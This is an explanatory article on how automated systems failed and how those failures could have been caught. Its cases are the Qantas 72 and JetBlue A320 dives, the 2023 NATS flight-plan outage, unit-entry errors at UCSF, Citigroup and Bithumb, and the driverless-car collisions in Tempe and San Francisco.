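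Investigators never determined what triggered the fault. They judged it unlikely to be a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth. They could neither confirm nor exclude a strike by a high-energy particle from the atmosphere.

Such a particle can change data in a computer chip without damaging the chip. Computers store numbers as bits, which are each 0 or 1. In eight bits, the number 2 is 00000010. If a particle flips the last bit, the number becomes 3. If it flips the second bit from the left, which is worth 64, the number becomes 66. The same physical event can cause a small error or a large one. A flip in a program's instructions, or in the record of where it keeps its data, can have stranger effects, possibly including a mix-up of labels. Designers can protect a memory chip by storing extra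 bits with each number, which let the computer detect a flip and often correct it.

The evidence is mixed on whether particle strikes caused the Qantas 72 fault. The processor modules of the two affected units lacked the error correction that the manufacturer added to units made after 2002, and such particles are much more common at cruising altitude than on the ground. But particle levels were not unusual on the day of the flight, and chance strikes would be unlikely to produce the same rare fault twice in one unit out of more than 8,000. The ATSB suggested that some chips may be more susceptible than others with the same part number. It could not test this because taking the affected units to a suitable radiation facility was impractical.

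### How the gap survived testing

The A330 initially used the older A320's angle-of-attack algorithm, which had no 1.2-second hold. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system, both right-hand vanes temporarily gave wrong readings and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to fix this problem, and the redesign introduced the gap.

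Airbus also reviewed and tested the new version. Its safety assessment correctly listed the danger of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was two air data units sending wrong values at the same time. It put the probability of this below one in a billion flight hours. That calculation may have been correct, but the dive on Qantas 72 involved only one faulty unit.

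The engineers had considered spikes, but had seen very few on any one flight. The ADIRU's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail. Tests focused on known failures, the problem from the 1991 flight, and whether the redesign had broken anything. Nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the gap by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. This would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but seems reasonable for a small change to a function that can pitch the aircraft down.

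Outside oversight was unlikely to help. The European regulator told the investigators that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at this kind of change during development and would usually see only the final design.

Regulators classed the failure as "hazardous", the second-highest severity level, for which the guidance allowed at most one occurrence in 10 million flight hours. The A330 and A340 met that limit, with one occurrence in more than 28 million hours. Airbus's own target was stricter, at less than one in a billion. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, but on that evidence the aircraft missed Airbus's target by a factor of up to 36.

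The corrected algorithm still averages sources 1 and 2 but no longer holds an old value. It compares the three sources in additional ways, and if one keeps jumping, it ignores that source for the rest of the flight. The old 1-second test could not catch such a source because each spike lasted less than a second. Qantas had an interim version on its A330s by November 2009, and European regulators certified the new software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models during 2011.

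### The JetBlue A320 and the recall of 2025

The A320 had kept its older algorithm, so spikes like those on Qantas 72 would not have affected it much. The fault on JetBlue flight 1230 apparently arose later in the path from input to action, in a computer that controls the elevators.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Adam Report (2026), which reproduces text from the NTSB's preliminary report, lists 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board. The injured were 18 passengers and four cabin crew, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Fifteen people went to hospital, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

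The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes JetBlue's service report to the FAA, which states that the cockpit had shown a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and that technical staff identified that computer as the cause from the flight recorder data. JetBlue replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the dive probably happened during a switchover between ELACs and lasted about 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

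Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. It requested immediate changes to around 6,000 A320-family aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), concerned ELACs with software version L104.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change compulsory on the same day, 28 November, with an emergency order, *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025). Airlines had to go back to version L103+ before an affected aircraft's next flight after 29 November. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to take an aircraft to a place where mechanics could do the work. The US regulator issued a matching order that day, according to FAA (2026). Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that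 the US order covered about 545 aircraft.

ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes the repair for most aircraft as essentially the reversal of a recent software update, which mechanics could do between flights in a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Reverting to an earlier version can fix a fault before anyone fully understands it, provided that the update introduced the fault.

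On 8 July 2026, EASA replaced its emergency order with *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which also allows airlines to install newer ELACs that do not have the problem. EASA warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits, which is far more serious than what happened to JetBlue.

### The dispute over solar radiation

Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that the French investigators did not list solar radiation as a likely cause and mentioned an ELAC switchover instead. The lawyers also allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch across its fleet. The published record of the case does not show that a court has tested this allegation. If true, it would weaken the explanation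 that a rare particle strike was the cause.

The argument about the switchover is weaker. The BEA's notice contains only preliminary information from the US authorities, and it describes when the dive happened without explaining the cause. A switchover also doesn't rule out radiation, because a particle could corrupt data in one computer, which would then hand over to the other.

The public evidence for a faulty computer is much better than the evidence for radiation. JetBlue's staff traced the fault to ELAC 2 from recorded data, while the radiation finding came from a preliminary analysis by Airbus, which had an interest in the result. EASA's order of July 2026 does not mention radiation, and it calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". A flipped bit leaves no damage behind, so nobody may ever prove what happened on this flight. But Airbus could expose both software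 versions to the same radiation, or deliberately flip the same bits in each, and publish the results. If L104 failed more often, the recall would be justified whatever had caused the dive.

### Which layers of redundancy worked

On Qantas 72, two of the three duplicated sensor values were right, and the computers detected that the third was wrong. The failure was in the rule for combining the values, which for one moment did not use the comparison. Duplicating the computers did not help because they all followed the same rule.

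JetBlue's aircraft seems to have had the opposite problem. If the fault lay in an ELAC, the computer could have turned good sensor data into a wrong command. The backup probably helped, since control returned within about 5 seconds with the autopilot still engaged, but this was too slow to prevent injuries. It is less certain that the second ELAC was a fully independent backup. EASA required airlines to replace every affected ELAC on an aircraft, and two computers with the same software would share any weakness in it. One particle is unlikely to disable both at once, but a solar storm raises the risk for both and for every other aircraft in its path.

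A test before departure would probably not have revealed either fault. The Qantas unit worked normally after a restart and later passed extensive tests. A computer with a flipped bit also works again once the correct data is restored. Engineers have to look for such faults during development by feeding false values into a working system and observing how it responds.

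## The British air traffic control failure of 2023 and a duplicated waypoint name

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the company that runs air traffic control in most of Britain's controlled airspace. The outage lasted almost six hours and disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. The airline had filed the plan correctly, and the European system that forwarded it had converted it without error, unlike the false data that made Qantas 72 dive. NATS's software confused two waypoints that share the code DVL, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy, and shut itself down, as did the backup seconds later.

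### What the system does with a flight plan

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace files a flight plan, which gives the aircraft's type, speed, callsign and route. The route is mostly a list of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Most have five-letter names, but some older ones have three. After the failure, Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel. The panel's final report, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), estimates that over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another. International standards call for waypoints with the same name to be far apart. The distance helps a pilot tell a waypoint in North Dakota from one in Normandy, but it doesn't help a program that compares only their names.

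Flight plans for European airspace go first to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Its computers add more waypoints along the route and send each country concerned a message containing both the airline's original plan and the longer list. At NATS, a message switch passes the message to a system called FPRSA-R, which works out the part of the route in British airspace and sends it to the system that supplies controllers with flight data. FPRSA-R typically handles 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times. The controllers' system stores data for the next four hours, so they don't lose everything at once if new data stops arriving.

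### From Devil's Lake to Deauville

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It reached NATS at 8:32 in the morning, about four hours before the aircraft was due in British airspace. FPRSA-R then went through these steps:

1. It searched the longer list for the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace. It found APSOV, which was also in the airline's plan.
2. It searched for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so the name was missing from the airline's plan. The rules allow this, and the software was designed to cope with it by trying the next point along the route.
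3. The next point, ETRAT, was missing from the airline's plan too.
4. After that came DVL, for Deauville. Eurocontrol had also added this point, but the airline's plan did contain a DVL. It stood for Devil's Lake, about 4,000 nautical miles away, near the start of the route. The letters matched, so the software accepted it.
5. FPRSA-R now had a flight that left British airspace long before entering it, and it could not extract a route between the two points. It raised a critical exception, an error of last resort for when software has no other way to continue. It then disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode.

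In its final incident report, NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide for the failure to occur. The route had to include two waypoints with the same name, one on each side of British airspace, with the second close to the exit point. The airline's plan had to include the first waypoint but omit both the second and the exit point. The same flight had operated before without trouble because its track varied from day to day.

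In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) called it "certain" that nobody had ever filed such a plan before, because FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without losing both the primary system and the backup. Later evidence undermines this inference. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 software and found that it would have flagged the result as implausible, passed the plan to staff and continued processing the others. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote much of the software in 2021. The new version lacked this plausibility check and had been in use for only about two years when it failed. Staff could therefore have handled a similar plan manually before 2021 without anyone remarking on it.

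NATS and Frequentis Comsoft both argued that testing could not reasonably have revealed such a rare combination. The CAA's panel was more critical because NATS's design document had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the programmers had left that logic out. The panel expected Frequentis Comsoft to test each specified function and NATS to confirm the result. NATS replied that checking a supplier's code was not its job. That seems fair, but NATS could have tested the system with an impossible route without reading the code.

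The regulator did not audit the 2021 rewrite because it thought the change unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. It was right in a narrow sense, since the failure led to no reported safety incidents, but its test for choosing which changes to audit gave little weight to how many flights would be cancelled if the system stopped.

### An identical backup

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, and stood in a separate room, but it ran the same software. When the primary system disconnected, the backup took over, received the same plan and reached the same impossible result. Both were out of service within about 20 seconds.

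As on Qantas 72, this was a common-cause failure. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was meant mainly for hardware and connection failures. It did not protect against a message the software could not process, because the system delivered that message to the second copy as soon as the first stopped. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have ruled this out.

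The panel also asked why the backup did not run different software. NATS uses different backup software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that development, integration and safety testing made it expensive. Neither company knew of another air traffic control provider that used it for flight plans. Different software might have worked better for NATS than on the A330, where separate teams worked from the same incomplete specification. NATS's document covered the problem, so a second team might have implemented what the first one missed. However, separately written programs can still share mistakes, and setting the message aside would presumably have been cheaper.

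### Whether the system should have stopped

NATS defends the shutdown as a safe way to fail. Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and predict conflicts between their paths, so a false route could mislead them. The software also could not determine whether the problem was confined to one plan. If FPRSA-R itself had been corrupting routes, continuing to run would have sent controllers more corrupted routes. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose any message, because airlines amend their plans and an amendment makes no sense without the original.

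NATS also told the panel that the error stopped the software from finishing the checks that would have taken the plan out of the queue, so the system could not hand it to staff. That was a weakness of the 2021 software, since the 2018 version could do this. NATS itself accepted in its preliminary report that removing the message would have been a better way to handle the error. After lengthy discussions with the company, the panel still held that the design should have isolated data that could stop the system, for example by quarantining it.

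The shutdown protected controllers from one false route but cut off the correct data for every other flight. The stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route and level. NATS expected to have to control many aircraft with incomplete information, a danger similar to the one the shutdown was meant to prevent. NATS kept flights safe by restricting traffic.

The best argument for stopping is that the fault might be wider, but this is a stronger reason to stop after several failures than after one. The system could set aside the first plan it cannot process, along with any later amendments, alert staff and continue. It would shut down if, say, three plans failed within ten minutes. Staff had about four hours before this aircraft reached British airspace. NATS's seven manual terminals could together enter about 60 plans an hour, so one terminal could have entered this plan in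 roughly seven minutes.

### Why the repair took six hours

FPRSA-R's log recorded that something had gone wrong but did not identify a single flight plan as the cause. The engineers worked through four levels of support, from the general team on site to the manufacturer:

| Local time | Time since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:59 | 0:27 | The on-site team tries to restart the software |
| 9:06 | 0:34 | The team contacts a system specialist on standby at home |
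| 10:12 | 1:40 | Remote attempts have failed, and the specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives after a journey through heavy traffic |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | Full hardware restarts begin, and NATS contacts its design expert |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The design expert calls the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the message |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |

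Restarting FPRSA-R could not have worked, because the message switch kept each plan until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had processed it. FPRSA-R never finished processing this plan, so whenever the two systems reconnected, the switch sent it again and FPRSA-R shut down again. Staff had followed procedure and created a queue to hold messages back, but the queue held only new messages. According to NATS, staff believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for more complex faults inside FPRSA-R.

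Frequentis Comsoft had built both systems and knew how they interacted. It found the remedy 19 minutes into its involvement, before anyone understood why the plan caused the error. About 70% of the outage had passed by the first call to the company. The engineers had followed the escalation procedure, but it set no time limits for moving to the next level. After the manufacturer gave its advice, a password problem contributed to a further delay of 26 minutes. The specialist entered the right password on a server that did not hold the password database and so could not verify it.

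The specialist was at home because it was a public holiday with no maintenance planned, though it was also one of the busiest days of the year for air travel. NATS estimated that keeping such specialists on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested doing so only in busy periods. Having the specialist on site would have avoided the 95-minute wait, but the hardware restart he came in to perform also failed. His presence would have helped mainly by bringing forward the call to the manufacturer, which didn't require anyone to be on site.

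### Manual processing and the cost of the failure

Sixty plans an hour was less than a tenth of the normal busy rate. Staff had to use most of this capacity for updates to aircraft already in the air, so few new flights could depart. NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic in British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The restrictions did not apply to aircraft already flying or to departures from outside the European region, and staff found ways to exempt 365 other flights.

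A larger manual team would not have been a good solution. NATS calculated that matching 80% of the automatic capacity in the busiest seven months would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, and that these staff would make more errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not justified. More stored data would not have helped much either, because NATS expected to need restrictions after about two hours, once there were too many changes to enter by hand.

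NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but by then aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. According to the CAA, about 300,000 passengers had flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel estimated the cost at about £65 million for airlines and £75 million to £100 million in total. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, roughly 2% of the total cost.

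Passengers could not claim the usual fixed compensation, because the regulator considered the failure an "extraordinary circumstance" outside the airlines' control. Airlines still had to provide other flights, meals and hotels, and the panel heard from passengers who had waited months for refunds. The industry's anger at NATS is understandable, since the airlines paid for its failure. Airlines UK's *UK airlines response to Independent report into August 2023 NATS IT failure* (2024) called NATS's basic resilience planning inadequate.

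### What NATS and the regulator have changed

Within days, NATS began adding filters to catch flight plans that met the same conditions. On the night of 18 September 2023, it installed a permanent fix to stop the software from choosing the wrong duplicate.

The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the regulator, the government, airlines and airports. By December 2025, NATS had completed those on engineering cover, software assurance, its policy on using different software in backups, and earlier warnings to airlines, according to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The industry held its first joint rehearsal of a major incident in February 2025 and planned to repeat it every year. Two recommendations were still open, one for NATS to improve its contingency arrangements so that it can avoid or limit flight restrictions,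 and the other about a forum for senior leaders of NATS and its customers. The regulator expected to close both within a few months.

The regulator describes the other 32 as closed or integrated into practice, but it lists only 13 as complete and two as partly complete. The remaining 17 include stronger financial incentives for NATS, which it will not decide on until 2028, and consumer laws that the government has yet to pass.

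The panel criticised the system for being unable to isolate a bad message, but the 34 recommendations do not include this point. In July 2024, the regulator said it would work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R could keep running after unforeseen errors, but its 2025 status report does not mention the outcome. NATS plans to replace FPRSA-R in 2030. Until then, a flight plan that the software cannot process for some other reason could still stop both copies, unless NATS has also changed how the system handles such errors.

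## A hospital overdose and a trading error caused by the wrong unit

The flight plan that stopped NATS's computers contained a correct code that the software matched to the wrong place. A correct number can cause similar trouble when a computer gives it the wrong unit. In 2013, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) typed 160, the right number of milligrams for her patient, but the hospital's software read it as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In 2022, a London trader at the bank Citigroup typed 58 million, the right number of dollars, into a box for units of a share index. Both errors passed several checks, because people dismissed some of the checks and other checks repeated the mistake.

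### From one tablet to 38½

The patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who had come to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic, one tablet twice a day. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, heard about the case at an internal meeting, interviewed the people involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

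According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, the error began when a pharmacist told the doctor to correct her order so that the dose would be 160 mg. The doctor had written the original order in milligrams per kilogram, and the software kept whichever unit the user had chosen last. She typed 160, thinking it was the total dose.

Children's doses often depend on weight, and ordering software does the calculation. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, from a US government website on patient safety, describes how such software multiplies the dose per kilogram by the patient's weight, divides the result into the day's doses, and rounds each one to a measurable amount or a breakable fraction of a tablet. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) gives the result as 38.5 tablets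 of 160 mg each, which implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The dose and the tablet strength were both 160, so the software ordered one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed.

The intended dose was 160 mg for a 38.5 kg patient, or about 4.2 mg/kg. A dosing card from UMass Chan Medical School gives 4 to 6 mg/kg as the normal range for this antibiotic, measured by one of its two ingredients. A dose of 160 mg was therefore ordinary for this patient, but 160 mg/kg was about 27 times the normal maximum. A plausibility check should easily catch such an error, and the hospital's software did.

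### Five checks between the order and the patient

The doctor dismissed an alert warning of an overdose, and the pharmacist dismissed a second alert. In the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter said the pharmacist shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues, while alerts kept appearing for other medicines.

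The order then went to a $7 million robot, which collected the tablets. In earlier years a technician would have poured them from a jar, and Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway through and asked the pharmacist what was going on. This is likely but far from certain. PSNet describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000 mg. The correct dose required 4 vials, but the nurse took 32 from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags and an extra line to give the drug. The patient died within minutes.

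At UCSF, the tablets reached a nurse who had worked at the hospital for 10 months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, expecting the scan to show whether the dose was right, but the scanner only compared the tablets with the order. It showed that the boy needed 38 more, and she wondered if he was in a research programme.

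The boy took all the pills. His mother had told him to expect a lot of them before the procedure, so he too had a reason to accept the dose. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

The nurse told Wachter that she had found the order strange but that the system kept signaling that it was right. She knew a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it. Her reasoning would have been sound if each of them had judged the dose independently, but both had dismissed the alert, so their approval was weak evidence that the dose was correct. The barcode scan was even weaker evidence, because it would also have confirmed an order for 380 tablets.

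PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a similar case involving the wrong drug. The handwritten record correctly listed 300 mg of Dilantin, a brand of phenytoin, but the medicine cabinet's screen listed 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, because someone had entered the wrong name in the pharmacy's computer. Unlike the nurse at UCSF, this nurse had two conflicting sources, but she or he noticed the discrepancy and trusted the screen. By morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

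### Alert fatigue and override rates

Dismissing an overdose alert looks less careless given how many alerts the staff received. Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that in a single month, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists 160,000, or one every 14 seconds, day and night. The monitors in intensive care produced another 2.5 million. One nurse said she would start to worry about a patient if the alarms went silent.

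People who receive many needless warnings stop paying attention to the important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. PSNet cites reports that clinicians override as many as 96% of medication alerts. This is the top of an older range, so the usual rate is presumably lower, and it doesn't measure how many of the overrides were mistakes. Suppose one alert in a thousand concerns a dangerous order. A doctor who closes every alert unread is right 999 times out of a thousand and saves a good deal of time. Each dismissal is reasonable given those odds, but a doctor with this habit will also dismiss the alert about the dangerous order.

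Wachter concludes that unnecessary alerts are dangerous, and he would remove any alert that people always dismiss. This would reduce the number of alerts, but a hospital that looked only at how often staff dismiss an alert could remove ones it needs. If most overdose alerts concern doses slightly above the normal range, doctors will dismiss nearly all of them, but the same alert is still needed when somebody orders 39 times the right amount. It seems better to remove the alerts for small excesses and make the alerts for large ones harder to dismiss.

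Wachter told his interviewer, Sehgal, that he would avoid any hospital without electronic records, computerised ordering or barcoding. He also cited a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors that attributed 6% to technology. He thinks this is an underestimate, since few people would blame the technology for an error that got through because someone ignored the 58th alert of the day.

### Citigroup's US$444 billion basket

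Traders can also face hundreds of warnings on a single order. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority, which both supervise Citigroup's London firm, published notices about one such order. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes it minute by minute.

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a client asked the firm to sell futures on a world share index. A trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling US$58 million of European shares. The tool for working out which shares to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the order system, which had one box for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. At 8:54, the trader typed 58 million into the box for units.

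Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so $58 million was about 7,500 units. Instead, the system created a $444 billion basket of 349 orders in 13 countries.

The trader checked the result in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was not working, so the software used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on without looking at other fields, which displayed the correct total. With the price set to −1, the field simply repeated the typed number with a minus sign, so it would have appeared to confirm any amount.

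At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the full list ran to 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which traders could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which traders could override. One soft block concerned the size of the whole basket, but it gave no amount because of the missing price. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

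A final box then gave the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times what the trader wanted to sell, but the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's figures, which are rounded, show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | 444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | 248 billion |
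| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | 7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | 163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | 1.4 billion |

The trading algorithm also limited the damage, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. It was designed to spread each order over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received, which was still 24 times the intended sale. Within five minutes of the start, an index of European shares outside the UK was more than 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the two events coincided, but an unexpected sale of this size would probably push prices down.

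### How the error came to light

The trading system generated 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but the team that usually watched for them was on leave and had handed over to a desk that mainly dealt with clients' orders. That desk noticed the market falling and called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why, but didn't connect the fall to the alerts in its own system. A second monitoring team, whose software filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

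The trader found the mistake at 9:07 in a separate system that showed the firm's overall position. It should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. This system revealed the mistake because it reflected what the firm had sold, while the faulty field on the order screen reflected only what the trader had typed. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10.

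Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### What the hard blocks missed

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value because they did not depend on the trader's attention. The rest got through because the blocks applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock. A basket of 349 stocks could therefore reach $698 billion without any order exceeding the dollar limit.

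A hard block on the total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm did not introduce one in London until 11 days after the incident. It also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, said the firm had tested its systems one by one but had never followed an order through all of them.

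### A bitcoin payout in South Korea

A unit error multiplies the intended amount by the conversion factor between the two units. That factor was 38.5 for the boy at UCSF, 7,684 for Citigroup, and about 90 million for the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb, which mispaid a promotional reward on 6 February 2026. According to The National (2026), customers received 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $40 billion, instead of 620,000 won ($423), reportedly because an employee entered the amount in bitcoin. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice, and some customers sold before then. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) confirms the mistaken payouts and a sharp fall in the bitcoin price, but does not mention the unit. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*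 also reports the confusion of units, along with criticism that no second person had to approve the payment. The regulator now wants exchanges to check payouts against their ledgers and verify them more than once.

### When a hard stop is better than a warning

Hard stops work well for unit errors with large conversion factors, because the limit can be set far above any legitimate value and still catch the error. If UCSF's software had rejected any dose of this antibiotic above 60 mg/kg, ten times the usual maximum, it would have blocked the order for 160 mg/kg while almost never blocking a legitimate one. New York's $4 billion limit was similarly generous, at nearly 70 times the sale the London trader intended.

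The main objection to a hard stop is that it also blocks unusual orders that are correct. In medicine this could delay urgent treatment, such as when a doctor needs to order a very high dose at night and nobody is available to lift the block. The objection is strongest for limits close to the normal range, because doctors more often have good reasons to exceed them.

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows that such delays can do harm. In May 2018, a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the stock exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it into two smaller orders and got one in before the market closed. They noticed the rejected sale too late. The firm had bought 2 million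 shares without selling any, which pushed up the closing price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but Citigroup's software did not link the two orders or rank its alerts by size.

A hard stop therefore needs a quick way for a second person to release it. That person should have to look at the original request, since someone who sees only the order on the screen can check no more than the barcode scanner did. The delay is then the length of a phone call, which seems reasonable for a dose ten times the normal maximum but much less so for one 10% above it.

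A limit set at ten times the normal dose would miss some unit errors. *Medication Overdose* (Kaushal, 2003) describes a doctor who ordered phenytoin for a 15-year-old in "mg/kg/d" without specifying whether "d" meant day or dose. The boy received about three times the right amount, and the level in his blood reached 98, when it should have been between 10 and 20. A pharmacist noticed the mistake later that day and called the doctor.

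## Driverless car collisions in Tempe and San Francisco

A person supervising a driverless car may have only two or three seconds to notice a mistake, compared with the 14 minutes the trader in London had. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her movement each time. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, registered the collision as a side impact, and then pulled over with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

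### How a driverless car predicts movement

A driverless car detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software classifies each object, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian, and tracks it by linking its successive positions, which gives its speed and direction. It then uses the category and the track to predict where the object will go. If that path crosses the car's own, the car slows down or steers around the object.

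The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the agency's investigation in Tempe, explains how Uber's software made its predictions. Each category came with an assumed goal, so a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Three further rules made the category very influential:

- When an object's category changed, the software no longer used its earlier positions.
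- An object in the category "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was crossing at night, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened from the car's data and the video of its operator:

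| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; speed is 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | – |
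| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |
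| 0 | – | – | Impact at 39 mph |

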